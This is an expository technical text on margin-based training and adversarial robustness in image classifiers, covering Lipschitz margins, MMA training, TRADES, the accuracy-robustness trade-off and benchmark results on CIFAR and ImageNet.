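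Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proposed in 2018, limits how quickly the logits can change anywhere in the input space. If the function from input to logits has a Lipschitz constant of L, a perturbation of length c lowers the output margin by at most √2·cL. During training, the method adds √2·cL to every logit except that of the true class. If the true class still has the highest logit, no perturbation shorter than c can change the prediction.

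With L = 10 and c = 0.1, the added amount is about 1.4. Logits of 5 for the true class and 3 for the next-highest class pass this test, but logits of 5 and 4 do not. Passing the test proves robustness, which an attack can never do. However, L is the product of bounds for the individual layers, which usually overstates the network's steepness. Ding and colleagues note that such global limits are often so strict that they reduce accuracy.

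### Margins at the last layer and at every layer

Some losses act only on the last hidden layer. CosFace, a 2018 loss for face recognition, scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the activations and that class's weight vector. During training, it subtracts a fixed amount from the true class's cosine before comparing it with the others. Suppose the amount is 0.35, the true class has a cosine of 0.7, and the next highest cosine is 0.5. The subtraction lowers the true class's score to 0.35, below 0.5, so training keeps widening the gap even though the prediction was already correct. Because the loss depends on angles, longer activation vectors cannot produce the extra margin.

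Large-margin softmax, an earlier loss that also works with angles, improved clean accuracy about as much as the method of Yan and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, with one type of convolutional network, Yan and colleagues report test errors of 6.25% for cross-entropy, 5.92% for large-margin softmax and 5.85% for their own method. On digits, the errors were 0.41%, 0.31% and 0.33%. The implementations differ slightly, but gains of this size do not seem to require a large input margin.

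The layer where the margin is measured matters more for robustness, because a network can have a large margin in its last layer even when the decision boundary is very close to the image in input space.

Wei and Ma designed a training method to enlarge their all-layer margin, the smallest combined perturbation of all the layers that causes an error. For each batch of images, the method does the following:

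1. Compute how the loss changes with the activations at each chosen layer.
2. Shift the activations a short way in the direction that raises the loss, scaling each shift by the size of the layer's activations.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss of the perturbed network.

They took a single step to find the shifts. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the test error fell from 3.82% to 3.00%. Without data augmentation, it fell from 8.28% to 6.47%, and with 20% random labels, from 8.17% to 6.01%. On CIFAR-100 without augmentation, it fell by more than five percentage points. These figures are the lowest errors at any point in a single training run, so they are somewhat optimistic for both methods. The gains are still larger than those Yan and colleagues report for modern networks. Dropout, which also disturbs the hidden layers, did not give the same improvement.

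Wei and Ma also combined the method with adversarial training, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 54.5% to 57.6%. The attack used 50 steps and ten restarts, and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

### Why MMA training enlarges the input margin

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training perturbs each image by its own distance to the decision boundary, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses one perturbation size for all images. Ding and colleagues base the method on the fact that lowering the loss at an image's nearest boundary point can enlarge its margin.

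Let ℓ(δ) be the highest other logit minus the true class's logit at the input x + δ. It is negative where the network classifies the input correctly and zero on the boundary. Let δ\* be the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary, with length d, and suppose that there is only one such perturbation. The argument has four steps:

1. Before the update, ℓ is zero at δ\* and negative for every other perturbation of length d or less.
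2. A small change in the weights lowers ℓ at δ\* and, by continuity, at perturbations very close to δ\*. All of these now leave the prediction correct.
3. For the remaining perturbations of length up to d, ℓ was below zero by at least some fixed amount. If the change in the weights is small enough, it cannot raise any of them to zero.
4. No perturbation of length d or less now reaches the boundary, so the margin has grown.

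For a smooth function, the margin grows by approximately the reduction in ℓ at δ\* divided by the slope of ℓ there. In the earlier example, the true class leads by 1 − x², the input is at 0.5 and the boundary is at 1, so ℓ is x² − 1 and its slope at the boundary is 2. An update that lowers ℓ by 0.1 everywhere moves the boundary to √1.1 ≈ 1.049. The margin grows by 0.049, close to the predicted 0.1/2 = 0.05.

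Adversarial training with a fixed perturbation size gives no such guarantee when that size exceeds the margin. In the same example, a perturbation of size 1 leads to x = 1.5, where ℓ is 1.25. An update that changed ℓ to x − 0.9 would lower this worst-case value to 0.6, but it would also shrink the margin by moving the boundary from 1 to 0.9. When the perturbation size is below the margin, adversarial training raises a lower bound on the margin.

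In practice, MMA training searches for δ\* with projected gradient descent, then finds the boundary along the resulting direction by bisection. It trains on the boundary point only if the margin is below a chosen cap. On misclassified images, it minimizes the ordinary loss. Ding and colleagues also added the loss on unperturbed images, with a weight of one third. Without this term, the loss became so flat around the images that the attack had trouble finding the boundary.

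### Results and a stronger test

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value can change by at most a given amount. The number after each method is its fixed perturbation size or its cap, in units of 1/255. TRADES is a different form of adversarial training, described below.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust, 8/255 (%) | Robust, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, 8 | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 |
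| Fixed size, 16 | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 |
| Fixed size, 24 | 10.90 | 10.34 | 10.00 |
| MMA, cap 12 | 88.59 | 43.42 | 11.45 |
| MMA, cap 32 | 84.36 | 47.18 | 18.91 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 52.92 | 18.23 |

With a fixed perturbation size of 24, the trained network did little better than guessing. Increasing the size gradually from zero raised clean accuracy to 58.36%, as the argument about margins would suggest. MMA training worked even with a cap of 32. It also left fewer difficult examples with very small margins. In a separate comparison using Euclidean distances, 20.4% of 500 training images had a margin below 0.05 after MMA training, compared with 37.8% after training with a fixed size.

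These robust accuracies come from many runs of projected gradient descent, including attacks computed on other networks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) later tested the MMA network with AutoAttack, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 47.18% to 41.44%. The robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and its clean accuracy was 87.14%. At this perturbation size, ordinary adversarial training was better on both clean and robust accuracy. The comparison does not settle which method is better at larger perturbations, where MMA training with a cap of 32 had its main advantage over training with a fixed size of 8.

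MMA training uses cross-entropy to search for boundary points, and it may have moved the boundary away from the images mainly where it searched. This could explain what went wrong in the first evaluation. An attack that raises the cross-entropy loss left 50.12% of the images correctly classified by the MMA network, while an attack that targets nine other classes in turn left only 41.74%. For the network by Madry and colleagues, the two figures were 44.75% and 44.28%.

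### Average margin and smallest margin

Enlarging the average margin can conflict with enlarging the smallest one. Suppose one class has nine examples at (4, 0) and one at (0, 3), and the other has nine at (−4, 0) and one at (0, −3). The table compares three linear boundaries through the origin.

| Weight vector | Margin of the nine | Margin of the tenth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
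| (0.96, 0.28) | 3.84 | 0.84 | 3.54 |
| (0.997, 0.083) | 3.99 | 0.25 | 3.61 |

The first boundary maximizes the smallest margin, and the last maximizes the average margin. For perturbations of length 2, the first boundary protects every example, while the others protect 90%. For perturbations of length 3, the first protects none, while the others still protect 90%. Which boundary is more robust therefore depends on the size of the perturbation.

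Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, observed this conflict during ordinary training. They trained a linear classifier to separate handwritten zeros from ones. Its smallest margin rose towards that of a support vector machine, while its average margin fell sharply in the first few epochs and then kept falling. The estimated margins of small neural networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. This pattern fits the earlier theory that gradient descent concentrates on the examples with the smallest output margins. But Wu and Yu point out that the conflict depends on the dataset, and that one can construct data in which both margins grow together.

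Their remedy approximately limits how much each layer can stretch distances and rewards larger margins in the last hidden layer. In a network with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, the average input margin rose from 0.17 to 0.54, and accuracy under perturbations of length 0.4 rose from 9.95% to 35.67%. Clean accuracy fell from 54.04% to 50.36%. Most of the improvement came from limiting the stretching, which alone raised the average margin to 0.45 and accuracy under perturbations to 32.62%.

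The results for their convolutional networks are harder to believe. Their standard digit network appeared to keep 87.52% accuracy under perturbations of length 2, whereas that of Paiton and colleagues kept only 1.77%. The attack probably failed, perhaps because of vanishing gradients.

Rewarding the average margin without a limit can also reduce clean accuracy. An easy example far from the boundary then counts as much as a difficult one next to it, so the boundary may move closer to the difficult examples if this increases its distance from the easy ones. Yan and colleagues tested several ways to prevent this on the digit network whose error was 1.79% with cross-entropy alone. They applied the reward either to all examples or only to those with the smallest margins in each batch, and varied how quickly the reward levels off as the margin grows.

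| Reward | Error, all examples (%) | Error, smallest margins only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.26 | 1.28 |
| Inverse | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| Exponential | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The linear reward never levels off, and applying it to all examples produced a worse network than ordinary training did. With the exponential reward, an example's influence is proportional to e^(−cd), where d is its margin and c is a constant. At c = 1, an example with a margin of 1 has about 20 times the influence of one with a margin of 4. When the reward levels off this quickly, restricting it to the examples with the smallest margins makes little difference.

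The cap in MMA training has a similar purpose, and Wu and Yu stop rewarding hidden margins above a threshold. The threshold γ in the loss of Elsayed and colleagues should have the same effect, but they set it to 200 or 1,000 for digits. Two digit images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most 28 apart. If the pixels were scaled this way, no true input margin could reach γ, and the loss would hardly ever stop pushing an example away from the boundary.

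### The case for a trade-off with accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually have lower clean accuracy than standard ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data for which this is unavoidable. Each example has a label of 1 or −1 and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the label with a probability of, say, 95%, and otherwise has the opposite sign.
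- Many weak features each equal a small multiple of the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and the multiple is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

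An adversary who may change each feature by 0.06 can shift that average from 0.03 to −0.03 and make it almost always wrong. The strong feature hardly changes, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an error of at most e on unperturbed examples has a robust accuracy of at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times e. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

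Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) developed TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from an identity that connects both kinds of accuracy with the input margin:

robust error = clean error + share of examples classified correctly but with a margin below the perturbation size.

In the 2020 re-evaluation with AutoAttack, the TRADES network had a clean error of 15.08% and a robust error of 46.92%. The difference, 31.84%, is the share of images that were on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it. The TRADES loss has one term for each part of the robust error: cross-entropy on the unperturbed image, and a penalty on how much the prediction can change within the allowed perturbation. The weight on the second term controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Splitting the robust error this way doesn't by itself imply a trade-off,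 because both parts could be zero.

Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, looked inside adversarially trained networks for the cause of their lower accuracy. As they increased the perturbation size in training, both the generalization gap and test accuracy fell, and the output margins of test images gathered around zero. They argue that the network becomes less steep in all directions, including those that distinguish the classes, and that more images end up slightly on the wrong side of the boundary.

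A network can have small output margins and still have large input margins, and dividing all its logits by ten would concentrate the output margins around zero without causing any errors. The observed concentration is therefore consistent with Wen and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Distances between the classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in common image datasets. They found that the two closest images of different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set are about 0.21 apart in the maximum norm. The usual perturbation size is 8/255, or 0.031, so even these two images are nearly seven perturbations apart.

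If the distance between any two classes is at least 2r, one classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to every perturbation smaller than r. It assigns an input to the class with the nearest member:

1. Start from an image of class A and move it by less than r.
2. The original image is still less than r away, so the distance to class A is less than r.
3. Every image of another class was at least 2r from the original, so it is still more than r away.
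4. The nearest member therefore belongs to class A.

For CIFAR-10, r is about 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation size. This argument does not apply to the data of Tsipras and colleagues because the classes overlap. Gaussian noise can give a weak feature any value in either class, so no positive distance separates the two classes.

However, finite samples cannot rule out such an overlap. Among 50,000 examples drawn from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The classes would look extremely well separated compared with a perturbation of 0.06, but no classifier for this distribution is both accurate and robust. The distances in CIFAR-10 prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists for the images in the collection. Extending this conclusion to new photographs requires assuming that the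 classes stay apart, which is plausible because people rarely classify an image differently after such a small perturbation.

The classifier in the proof also requires access to every member of each class, including the test images. Copying the label of the nearest training image works poorly for photographs, since two pictures of the same kind of object can differ in almost every pixel. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods and poor generalization. In their experiments, robust training methods had larger generalization gaps than standard training, and adding dropout narrowed those gaps.

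### How large the cost is in practice

Bunzel compared 186 robust networks, published up to 2024, with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture. For perturbations in the maximum norm, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points if only exact architectural matches are counted. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their standard counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The averages include early networks with weak results, but some robust networks also had extra training data, which makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it would be with equal data.

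The most robust networks lose less clean accuracy. In April 2026, a network from 2024 was still first in RobustBench's public ranking for CIFAR-10. This very large Wide ResNet, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% for perturbations of up to 8/255. A smaller standard Wide ResNet in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 96.0%. The second-place entry adds an operation to an adversarially trained network after training. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that accounted for the added operation lowered it to 73.10%.

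With 100 classes, the best robust networks are much less accurate. The top CIFAR-100 network in the RobustBench ranking, from 2023, has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy, even though its training included 50 million synthetic images.

Newer methods have improved both clean and robust accuracy over older forms of adversarial training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports such improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, *Generalist++* (2025) raised the clean accuracy of a robust ResNet-50 from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points. By comparison, the standard ResNet-50 that Yan and colleagues started from had a clean accuracy of 76.15%.
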